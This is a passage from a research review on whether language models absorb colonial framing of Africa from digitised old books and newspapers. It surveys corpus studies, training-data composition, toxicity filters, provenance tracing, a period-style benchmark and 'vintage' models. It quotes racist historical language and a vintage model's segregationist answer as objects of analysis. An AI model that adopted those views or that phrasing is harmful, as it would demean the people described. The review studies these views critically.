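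Advertisements had a similar influence in the Caribbean. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) analysed about 5.9 million sentences from English-language newspapers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They identified references to people, sorted these by race and gender, and calculated which adjectives were associated with each group. White men were associated with "brave" and "ingenious", non-white men with "active" and "tall", white women with "beautiful" and "pretty", and non-white women with "elderly".

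Enslavers also used words such as "active" and "elderly" when selling people or describing those who had escaped, so these lists reflect more than the opinions of white colonists. One of the printed examples offers a "strong active" girl for sale and adds that she is a good cook. Borenstein and colleagues suspect that advertisements also explain why the adjectives for non-white women were, surprisingly, the most pleasant of any group. Sellers were praising the women they offered for sale. Positive words can therefore come from brutal texts, and a model trained on such notices might learn to describe black people by their bodies without learning any insults.

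*Slavery and Britain in the 19th century* (McEnery, Baker and Brezina, 2021) uses just under two billion words of the *Liverpool Mercury* to trace attitudes to slavery in a port that had profited from the trade. It tracks how the collocates of chosen words changed over time, and much of the study is about how to do this with badly scanned text.

In *Historical Representations of Social Groups Across 200 Years of Word Embeddings from Google Books*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used embeddings from 850 billion words of English-language books to track the words associated with fourteen groups, including black and white people, from 1800 to 1999. At least half of the most strongly associated words changed from one decade to the next, but each group's words stayed about as positive or negative on average. If this also holds for writing about African places, modern books could pass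 on old attitudes in new words. That would strengthen the rival explanation that a model gets its colonial-sounding prose from recent text rather than from colonial-era text.

Only two of these collections concern Africa throughout:

| Study | Kind of writing | Relation to Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Kerby and colleagues | Travel accounts up to 1900 | Direct, with nearly half the pages on North Africa |
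| Fitzmaurice | Newspapers, official papers, debates, letters | Direct, mainly southern Africa |
| Matthews and colleagues | French books, 1825–1950 | One part of the French empire among others |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two Dutch newspapers, 1860–1960 | Some terms for Africans, but mostly the East Indies |
| Borenstein and colleagues | Caribbean newspapers | People of African descent in the Caribbean |
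| McEnery and colleagues | One Liverpool newspaper | The slave trade and slavery |
| Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji | English-language books, 1800–1999 | Black people as a social group |

The two direct studies broadly support the claim that these sources contain colonial framing. Travellers judged African customs by Christian standards, and officials and settlers turned "native" into a racial category. Neither study measures how often such framing occurs, and none of the seven compares genres while keeping the place the same. Counting the words that appear near "Africa" in travel books, novels and philosophical works from the same decades would partly fill this gap, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

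### Scanning errors

All these studies except Fitzmaurice's depend heavily on optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts scanned pages into text but makes many mistakes with old print. Until about 1800, English printers used a long form of the letter s that looks almost like an f, so OCR often turns "house" into "houfe". Borenstein and colleagues list 110 common errors in the newspapers they used, including "Eugland" and "goveroment".

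Nonsense words are fairly easy to remove, but some scanning errors produce real words. Among the most distinctive words in Kerby and colleagues' early exploration topic are "fame", "weft", "reft" and "loft", which are almost certainly "same", "west", "rest" and "lost" with the long s misread. Kerby and colleagues kept only words in a list of 66,434 English words, which removed "houfe" but not "fame". They attribute the topic's disappearance during the eighteenth century to better maps and navigation, but printers were also abandoning the long s towards the end of that century. The topic does include references to early voyages, such as the king of Portugal and Malacca, but the software seems to have grouped these pages partly by their typeface.

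The scans also contain modern text. The words most specific to the Fertile Crescent topic include "google-book", "copyright-holder" and "domain-books", which evidently come from the notice that Google puts at the front of its scans. The notice does little harm in a study of topics, but it shows that a scan of an 1850 book can include sentences from the twenty-first century.

Researchers can reduce the damage but not remove it. Borenstein and colleagues tested whether embeddings placed a misspelled word close to the correct one. When they used whole words as units, the correct word was among the five nearest neighbours in up to 64% of cases, compared with at most 41% when they used pieces of words, as most modern language models do. However, the embeddings based on pieces gave more consistent results when the researchers repeated the training. McEnery and colleagues report that collocates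 remain usable in poor text with suitable settings. Rare words are affected most. In *De Telegraaf* for 1900–1939, for example, the neighbours of "Moor" include "aooll", "omke", "latne", "rfnt" and "axy".

### Whose writing survives

The archives also reflect what people chose to print, keep and scan. Kerby and colleagues searched in English, and a French traveller's account was about 45 percentage points less likely to reach their corpus than a comparable British one. Translators often favoured the most exciting or patriotic explorers, so the foreign books in the corpus are probably more dramatic than those left out. The Caribbean collection over-represents the former Danish islands, partly because the Danish government paid to digitise their newspapers. The French sentences are spread very unevenly over time, with 4,942 from 1851–1875 and 92,767 from 1901–1925.

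European mapmakers copied the "Mountains of Kong", a West African range that never existed, from one map to another for much of the nineteenth century. Writers also borrowed descriptions of people, as Hegel did from missionaries and travellers. Ten books with the same story about an African king may therefore rely on one witness, so word counts can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Language models also learn from repeated text, so the copies could affect what they write.

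The most serious gap is the lack of African authors. Europeans wrote most of the travel accounts, even though they depended on African guides and porters, some of whom had been on more expeditions than their employers. In the Caribbean newspapers, only about 1.4% of the people the software identified were non-white. White people wrote nearly all the descriptions of them, and no statistical method can recover views that the newspapers did not print.

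Africans also published a great deal during this period. John Tengo Jabavu founded the isiXhosa newspaper *Imvo Zabantsundu* in 1884, and its readers could follow elections, land disputes and arguments about schooling. A search for English travel books would miss it. If more of this writing had entered the large English collections in translation, their record of these decades would be less uniform. Some African criticism of colonial rule, such as Plaatje's book, was also available in English from the start.

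Even a complete archive would contain words that have changed their meaning. Kerby and colleagues compiled 147 names for maize to trace how the crop spread, and "corn" accounted for 82% of the matches. Many of their travellers were British, and in British usage "corn" could mean wheat, barley or any other grain, whereas in American English it means maize. Some of the early maize in their results may therefore have been sorghum or millet, the native crops they were comparing it with. "Savage" is similarly ambiguous, since older writers also applied it to landscapes and wild plants.

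## Old books in today's training data

The archives show that old print contains colonial framing, but a model can learn that framing from old print only if developers include it in the training data. Outsiders cannot check whether the leading companies do. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the exact training data behind ChatGPT and Claude remain undisclosed. However, several research groups have published complete training sets, so the old text in those can be counted.

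### How much old text there is

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English dataset of about three trillion tokens, which the Allen Institute for AI used to train its first OLMo models. The dataset's only book collection comes from Project Gutenberg, a website of digitised books, most of them out of copyright.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2,479 | 81.0% |
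| Computer code | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit posts | 89 | 2.9% |
| Scientific papers | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% |

Project Gutenberg supplies 6.0 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or about one token in 510. This is only a rough estimate of the old text in Dolma, because Project Gutenberg includes some newer books and its catalogue is a poor guide to when a book first appeared. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) describes how researchers had to estimate the dates from authors' lives, catalogue records and a language model's answers.

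The web pages add more uncertainty, because people post old novels, sermons and travel journals online, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the web text is old. If 1% of Dolma's web text were old, it would add 24.8 billion tokens, four times as many as Project Gutenberg, and raise old text's share of the whole dataset to 1.0%.

Newer OLMo models may have even less text from old books in their training data. OLMo 2's pretraining data contain about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists all seven sources, and Project Gutenberg is not among them. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that small sources may have little effect in pretraining, so the developers prefer to save valuable ones for a later stage.

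A source's share of a collection can also differ from its share of the tokens a model trains on. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. Repeating Project Gutenberg six times in Dolma would raise its share to 36 billion of 3,089 billion tokens, or 1.2%.

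These low figures are a problem for the claim about genre prompts. In the toy calculation, raising old text from 4% of the weight to 30% required travel prose to be about ten times as common in old writing as in modern writing. If old text starts at 0.2%, travel prose would have to be about 214 times as common, since (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.002 / 0.998) ≈ 214. But the relevant figure is old text's share of the writing about a particular place, which could be much higher for a former colonial outpost that few people write about today than for Cairo or Cape Town.

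### Why old books are easy to obtain

In the United States, copyright in early twentieth-century books expires no later than the end of the 95th year after publication. Books from 1930 therefore entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, and anyone in the country may now copy and train on books published before 1931. The cut-off was 1929 when Kandpal and colleagues assembled their collection in late 2024. Other countries have different rules. HathiTrust offers researchers in the United States at least 5.4 terabytes of scanned public-domain books, but offers those elsewhere only 3.4 terabytes, according to its *Requesting and Using Research Datasets*.

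Developers who want to avoid copyright lawsuits therefore have a reason to use old books. This choice also affects whose view of Africa a model learns. *Heart of Darkness* is free to use, while Achebe's 1958 novel *Things Fall Apart* remains under American copyright until the end of 2053. Plaatje's book is also free to use, but most African fiction and scholarship written after independence is not.

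The supply of old books has grown since Dolma. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released 983,004 public-domain Harvard Library volumes that Google had scanned. They contain 242 billion tokens, about forty times as many as Dolma's Project Gutenberg books. About two thirds of the scanned collection has usable dates. Of those volumes, 89% were published between 1820 and 1920, and 54% between 1880 and 1910, when European powers were conquering and dividing most of Africa.

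Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built *Common Corpus*, a training set made entirely of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Old books and newspapers make up 886.0 billion of its 1,998.6 billion tokens, or 44.3%. A model trained on this collection would exceed the toy calculation's 30% before any genre prompt had an effect. If a developer instead added all this old text to a collection of 14 to 36 trillion tokens, the range they report for recent large models, it would make up 2.4% to 6.0% of the total.

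### Which genres the old text contains

Much of the old text in these collections has little to do with travel, fiction or philosophy. Newspapers make up at least 35% of the old text in Common Corpus. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a classifier on catalogue entries to sort the Harvard books by subject. It assigned 23.8% of the volumes to language and literature, 12.9% to law, and 11.6% to a class that combines philosophy, psychology and religion. Travel books would mostly fall under geography and anthropology (2.4%) or the history of regions outside the Americas (0.7%). These two classes contain about 33,000 volumes covering every continent, so books of African travel are a small part of the collection.

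Fiction may be a stronger case. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests involved creative writing, such as stories or role-play. They argue that web-based training sets contain little creative writing and that old books could fill the gap. If developers add old books for this purpose, a request for a short story would draw on old text more than a request for facts would, and selection depends on that difference. The effect would be smaller in a model also trained on modern novels and fan fiction.

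No one has published a count of how common each genre is in old and modern writing about the same place. The register labels that Myntti and colleagues used do not include dates. The Harvard books are dated, but only 9.9% of their catalogue records specify a genre or form. Researchers could run a register classifier on the dated books and on modern web pages, then compare the passages that mention, say, Ethiopia. They would first have to check that the classifier works on Victorian prose.

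### How curators handle harmful passages

Cargnelutti and colleagues kept the original text and added a notice that it may contain racism, sexism and "colonial attitudes". Large web collections usually go through an automatic filter instead. Soldaini and colleagues trained classifiers on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic online comments, then deleted web sentences that scored above a threshold for hate or sexual content.

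Filters of this kind misjudge old prose. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing toxicity classifier on historical text. It scored a Bible passage about food laws and tithes at 0.99 out of 1, perhaps because of the archaic language. A French text quoting inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97, apparently because of its many capital letters and scanning errors. Lists of banned words have similar problems. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

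Arnett and colleagues mainly discuss false alarms like these, but a filter can also miss colonial framing. People who post abuse online usually insult a person or group directly, whereas a Victorian traveller could write that his porters had "the cheerful hearts and short memories of children" (an invented example) and mean it as praise.

Arnett and colleagues therefore built Celadon, a classifier for historical text. They had Meta's language model Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 on violence and on each of four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They wrote Llama's instructions after scoring only 15 passages themselves. They then trained Celadon, a much smaller and faster model, on about 640,000 of Llama's scores.

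On race and origin, Celadon gave the same score as Llama 95% of the time. However, 93% of the training passages had a score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. On a measure weighted to account for this imbalance, Celadon's accuracy was 73%.

A passage's total across the five scores determines what happens to it. The table shows how the rules apply to some invented passages, with the scores they would probably receive.

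| Passage | Likely scores | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Praises an ancient, empty land and omits the people who farm it | All 0 | Kept unchanged |
| States plainly that the local people are lazy and childish | Race 2 | Kept unchanged |
| Argues that Africans are inferior and that Europeans must rule them | Race 3 | Kept with a content warning |
| Also attacks their religion and calls for killing them | Race 3, religion 3, violence 3 | Rewritten by Llama |

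A passage must score at least 7 in total to be rewritten. The maximum score in each category is 3, so even the most extreme racism does not lead to a rewrite unless the passage also scores in at least two other categories. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve the historical character of the text. They also instructed Llama to keep the original style and tone when rewriting. A model could therefore still learn the register of a colonial travel book from a version without the insults.

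Langlais and colleagues later used Celadon to filter the old text in Common Corpus. Curators who serve historians may prefer not to filter at all. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a collection of Polish text from before 1918 and argues that suppressing the period's prejudices would make the collection less valuable for research. It recommends against offering models trained on this text to the public without a filter.

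### Searching for a model's words

Open training data also let researchers search the data for sentences a model writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in a few seconds. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data, stays within one sentence and isn't part of a longer match.

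Most of these matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool keeps only the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It judges how unusual a phrase is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. With invented frequencies, and treating each word as one token:

- "in the middle of the": 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰
- "prehistoric earth": 0.000002 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

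The two rare words get the lower number, so they rank as more unusual than the five common ones. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging can be misleading, since the combined passage may not occur anywhere in the data.

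A match proves that the training data contain those words, but not that the model learned them from the document on the screen. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction. A search for "incapable of self-government" could likewise return a colonial governor's memoir, a modern historian who quotes it, and a racist forum post. The ranking would not show which of them had influenced the model.

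The lack of a match also proves little. Conrad's "We were wanderers on a prehistoric earth" and the invented sentence "Driving into the valley felt like arriving before history began" both use the timelessness framing, but they share no distinctive words. A model could have learned this idea from Conrad and his many imitators without repeating their wording.

Tests on other material confirm that rewording defeats this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking its true source first, because each new name interrupted the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found little copying. About 1% of the copied tokens were in the decision itself, and 86% were in the reasoning before it. The decision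 is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

### Searching for associations

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B complete prompts about food and clothing for 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They then searched Dolma, the model's training corpus, for documents that linked each food or garment the model named to the culture in the prompt.

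A document counts for a culture if it mentions the food and the culture close enough together and focuses on that culture. To measure focus, Li and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of mentions of that culture divided by mentions of all others. With six mentions of Ethiopia and three of other cultures, the score is log₂(6/3) = 1, and the food must appear within 2,048 tokens of a mention of Ethiopia. With two mentions of Ethiopia and three of others, the score is about −0.6, and the food must appear within two sentences. For each culture, they then calculate the share of all documents mentioning the food that count. If one culture's share is far above the others, they classify its association with the food as memorised.

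By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments came from memorised associations. For less common cultures, the model often gave generic answers such as "t-shirt" or borrowed from another culture, for example by putting a Korean neighbour in a kimono. The same could happen with landscapes. A model trained on little text about Benin might describe it with stock phrases about Africa or scenery from Kenyan safaris, even if it had learned nothing from colonial books about Benin.

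Researchers could adapt this method to colonial framing by replacing foods with words such as "timeless" and recording the date and genre of each document. That would show whether, for example, Namibia is linked with "timeless" mostly in old travel books or in modern brochures. The method would miss framing that has no typical vocabulary, especially descriptions of a place as empty. Finding where an association is common also would not prove that those documents caused the model's answer.

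*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that four language models misrepresent minority writing systems in the same way and attributes this to five centuries of unequal written records. It infers this cause from the agreement between models instead of searching their training data. But models from different companies may learn from many of the same modern web pages, which could also make them agree.

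## Models asked to write like authors of 1831 to 1930

Researchers can study how much a prompt makes a model draw on old text by telling the model which year to write in and measuring how old its prose sounds. Searching the training data does not reveal this. A stated year is a much stronger cue than a genre, so if a model keeps writing modern prose when told that the year is 1913, a request for a travel piece is unlikely to make it write in the style of that period.

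### GPT-4o and GPT-1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave this task to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt included a passage from a book published between 1905 and 1914, stated the year, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. One version of the prompt contained a single example of period prose and another contained twenty.

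For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-1914, a small vintage model, meaning one pretrained only on text from before a cut-off date. It learned only from books published between 1880 and 1914. It often became incoherent, but it had no modern prose to imitate. GPT-4o and GPT-1914 each continued a passage about early cinema that ended by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images". GPT-1914 wrote "We shall here only mention that it can be applied with advantage", then gave muddled instructions about exposure times.

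People are bad at dating short passages, so Underwood and colleagues used a dating classifier. They took RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained it on American texts from 1810 to 2009 until it could estimate when a passage was published. Running it on many passages produces a spread of estimated years, and the researchers compared the spread for each model with the spread for real books. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

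JSD(P, Q) = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)

P and Q are the two spreads and M is their average. D(P, M) is the sum, over all years, of P × log₂(P / M). The divergence is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the classifier dates 80% of real passages before 1950 and 20% after, and does the reverse for a model's passages. M is then 50% for each period. D(P, M) and D(Q, M) both equal 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.28, so the divergence, which is their average, is also about 0.28.

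GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, and its estimated dates peaked in the twenty-first century. Neither stating the year nor adding nineteen more samples of period prose changed its output much, so the words "travel piece" seem unlikely to have done so.

Yet GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, scored 0.002 after the researchers fine-tuned it on about 2,000 passages and their continuations. That is very little text for learning how people wrote in a period. The model had probably learned most of this in pretraining but didn't use it when prompted, so in the terms of the claim, the style would be present but not selected.

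The classifier relies on coarse features of style, so the researchers also tested human readers. They chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. Some described non-European places, which writers of the time tended to discuss in racial generalisations. Experts first judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914 and found this very difficult. One question they faced was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

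An intruder test worked better. A new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three by models and one from a real book, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the later discovery, revealed that some prompted answers were not from the period.

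### How Chronologic scores an answer

Newer models do much better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors, whom models might have memorised, and looked for less common perspectives, including books published in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo, though they list no African city.

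Every question includes a description of its context, usually a date, a nationality, a kind of book and something about the author. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered it in 1922. Basu's real answer is that Indians had begun Western education themselves, long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. A model that made everyone in the period sound like a colonial official would lose points on this question.

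The benchmark scores style and substance separately. For style, the researchers trained a new dating classifier on 66,000 passages from 1700 to the 2020s. It misdates real passages too, by about 17 years for a single one, so they rank each answer against real passages of similar length and date. An answer at the 90th percentile sounds more modern than 90% of them. If a model's answers resemble real prose, their percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The date fidelity score measures how far they depart from that:

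date fidelity = 100 × (1 − (W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W is the distance between the model's percentiles and an even spread. W₀ is the distance real passages show by chance, and any model with a smaller W scores 100. If a model's answers were spread evenly across only the more modern half of the ranking, W would be 0.25. With a hypothetical W₀ of 0.02, the score would be 100 × (1 − 0.23 / 0.48) ≈ 52.

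For substance, an AI judge compares each answer with a real one. On 520 of the questions, mostly gap-filling and factual, the answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good. The other 346 include all those that ask for a new passage or line of dialogue, where many answers could be right. Here the judge compares the answer with several real and wrong ones, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a strength, much as chess ratings do:

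p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

One question concerns a US Army engineer's opinion in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones in coastal forts. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, and the best machine-written alternative had a strength of 1.34. GPT-4o's answer therefore had about a 5% chance of winning that comparison, from 1 / (1 + e^2.99). Its mistake was probably to say that both kinds would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which an engineer could not safely have predicted in 1861.

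A final step converts strengths to a scale of 0 to 100, on which real period answers average 90. GPT-4o's answer about the guns scored 16. Six human readers who ranked pairs of answers agreed with the scores 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time, so the scores are about as reliable as a human reader's judgment.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives results for four OpenAI models and for the chat version of Talkie-1930, a vintage model pretrained on English text from before 1931. "Generation" covers the questions that ask for new passages and dialogue. A positive error means the answers sounded too modern.

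| Model | Date fidelity | Average error in years | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 | 71.4 |
| Talkie-1930 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.9 |

When a question called for prose from 1880, GPT-4o's answers sounded on average like prose from 1959, and GPT-6 Astra's like prose from 1884. Individual answers can be further off than GPT-6 Astra's average error of 4.0 years, because answers that sound too old cancel out answers that sound too new. Even so, the 2025 finding that prompting does not work no longer holds for the strongest models.

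Underwood and colleagues suggest that the improvement may be a side effect of reasoning, the text that newer models write for themselves before they answer. Reasoning models could also recognise their own failures, picking a real passage over a poor answer they had written earlier 71% to 84% of the time. The claim about genre prompts concerns models that drift into old prose because a prompt resembles it, not models that deliberately work out how an engineer of 1861 would have written. Better deliberate control could make such drift rarer.

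The researchers also shuffled the descriptions among the questions, so that GPT-5.4 received each question with the wrong context. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, while its scores for gap-filling and knowledge fell by six or seven points. Date fidelity hardly changed, at 91.0, so the answers still sounded like period prose but suited the intended speaker less well. Describing who is writing, and for what kind of book, therefore influences what a model writes. However, the shuffle changed genre, author, nationality and date together, so the effect of genre alone cannot be determined from this test.

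### Caricature and retrieval

Even the best models scored well below 90, the average for real answers. Underwood and colleagues read the models' answers and found that they overplayed whatever departs from modern social norms. Characters in nineteenth-century novels said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women became exaggeratedly pious. The researchers describe this as a tendency and do not count how often it occurred.

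Imitations can also be too vague. For one question, a model had to write a sentence about sleeves in the style of an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It described a sleeve that was close at the shoulder, wide at the elbow and finished with lace for "a light and graceful effect". The real sentence listed blue pique, white linen braid, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, and contained no opinion. When asked to find the fakes, Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the imitation named no fabric and seemed to average the fashions of two decades.

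Colonial attitudes depart from modern norms, so a model asked to write as an explorer of the 1880s might describe Africa as dark and its people as savages. Post-training might equally produce an explorer with implausibly modern views. *Chronologic* does not report separate results for Africa or for race, so either is possible.

A model retrieving old text reproduces its patterns, including how often old writers used colonial framing. In caricature, the model reproduces a later idea of how those writers sounded, which it could have learned from historical novels, films and parodies. The invented rates from the earlier calculation illustrate how to tell the two apart. If 50% of old passages and 5% of modern ones contain the framing, no mixture of them can exceed 50%, so a model that used it in 80% of its passages would need another source. That source could be modern imitations of explorers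 if, say, 90% of them contained the framing and they made up three quarters of the mixture, with old passages making up the rest (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%).

A caricature would probably also leave out the dull parts of the originals. Kerby and colleagues found that real travel books gave much of their space to camps, rivers and treaties. An imitation that described drums in the night but never mentioned provisions would look more like a film than a traveller's journal. Removing old books from the training data would do little to prevent such caricatures, because a model could learn the same clichés from recent text.

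Readers may share the exaggerated idea of the past. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) asked two literature scholars to sort 20 paragraphs, half real and half written by a vintage model pretrained on text from 1800 to 1875. One scholar mistook 40% of the real paragraphs for machine text, and the other mistook 50%. One of them rejected a passage by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded to him like the 1990s. He accepted the model's account of country parish life as "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". Two readers are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that people coding colonial framing should compare a model's output with real writing from the period rather than their impression of it.

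### What vintage models write about race and empire

A vintage model learns only from old text, so its answers show what that text produces without a prompt to select it. The best-known example is Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released with the announcement *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions.

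In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) report asking Talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, because the association would harm the child, and that "Black and white should be kept separate". Their question mentioned race and called for a judgement, much as "What ails Ethiopia?" did, but it specified no period or genre. Talkie, which had only old text to draw on, still gave a segregationist answer. The six-part coding scheme has no category for segregation or for the inherited inferiority in GPT-3's essay, so a study of colonial framing would need to record such ideas separately.

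The answer has some bearing on whether prejudice survives post-training, because Talkie had been through it. Levine and colleagues used etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and similar works to teach it how to converse, then had Anthropic's Claude rate its answers. During that training, its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Prejudice evidently survived training in conversation, but that does not show that it would survive training aimed at reducing it, which commercial developers also use.

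Grigorian and Yaghoobian examined their own model's internal associations instead of its answers, mapping how closely it related fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The contrast fits what historians say about Victorian ideas of progress. However, the researchers chose terms from the vocabulary of empire, and their mapping method, t-SNE, reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances. Their training text was also mostly British. Parliamentary and legal documents made up 37% of it, travel and geography 2.2% and philosophy 0.8%, so the association may come more from official prose than from explorers' writing.

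Another vintage model, TypewriterLM, was trained on text up to 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also tried to keep modern attitudes out of its post-training, as they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. They limited its sample answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Some sample answers repeat parliamentary speeches of 1853 to 1864 word for word. Even so, information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached the model. The researchers traced it to journals founded before 1913, which the library had dated by their first issue. They add that modern social values could also have leaked in and would be harder to detect, so a vintage model's milder answers may not be purely historical.

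Makers of vintage models deal with offensive output in different ways. Ranke-4B's makers, whose family of models has cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, plan what daily.dev calls a "responsible access framework".

| Model | Training text | What its makers do about offensive output |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | Mostly British, 1800–1875 | Keep it deliberately, as "archival honesty" |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | Give a content warning but do not suppress it |
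| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | Promise warnings and guardrails in future releases |
| Ranke-4B | Cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 | Plan controlled access |
| Talkie-1930 | English, before 1931 | Gave a brief warning, then added a filter |

Talkie's filter is a second model that checks questions and answers and hides anything it flags behind a button labelled "Show it anyway". *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also put a moderated interface between the model and participants, who tried to predict Talkie's verdicts on 12 moral questions.

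Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that removing the prejudice would falsify the record that historians want to study. Talkie's makers argued similarly that they did not want to put "their thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues reply that the makers had already done so by choosing text that was easy to obtain, most of it probably by white, male and elite writers. They would prefer a warning that an answer represents a narrow part of the past. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made Ranke-4B, pass on another scholar's warning that such models may reproduce colonial hierarchies because of which documents survived and which ones libraries digitised.

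### Prompts that give no date

Stating a year in the prompt leads a model to draw on old text, whatever the genre. In the formula for conditioning, the year pushes the probability of an old document type close to 1. The claim about genre prompts concerns that probability when the prompt gives no year. GPT-6 Astra's date fidelity of 99.3 shows that the model can write like the 1880s on request, but it might still give old text only its ordinary weight when a user asks for a travel piece about Lake Tanganyika.

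Some informal evidence suggests that wording alone can change which period a vintage model's writing resembles. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports that asking Talkie for a poem with a capital D in "Discoveries" produced Victorian-sounding verse, while more modern wording produced a poem closer to the 1920s. When he asked 100 copies of the model what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. He thinks the chat version sounds like a late Victorian parlour because one of the manuals used to train it was an etiquette book from 1859. If so, the choice of genre unintentionally changed the model's apparent period, though through training rather than a prompt. Talkie also shifts only between past periods, whereas a commercial model would first have to shift away from the present.

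*Wieszcz-XIX* compares Polish models pretrained on text from 1800 to 1918 with two models trained on modern Polish. When prompted with text in period spelling, the models trained on the older text kept that spelling, while the modern ones kept it only partly. Typical genre prompts, unlike the prompts in this test, contain no period text.

The best available guide to drift in modern models is another test in *Chronologic*, where Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the real answer and the wrong ones. This test gives models no chance to plan before answering. Talkie-1930 ranked the real answer first on 24.9% of the generation questions, compared with 13.6% for a twin with the same design but trained on modern web text. Some other modern models did worse than guessing because they assigned higher probability to modern wording. The context descriptions had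 given every model the date and usually the kind of book. If modern wording often ranks higher even with both cues, a genre prompt with no date should affect style even less. However, colonial framing can also appear in modern brochure language, where neither the dating classifier nor the probability test would detect it.

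## Old stereotypes triggered by dialect and by colonial photographs

Two studies, one using a dialect and the other a set of colonial photographs, report that cues other than a date can bring back old associations nobody requested.

### The matched-guise method

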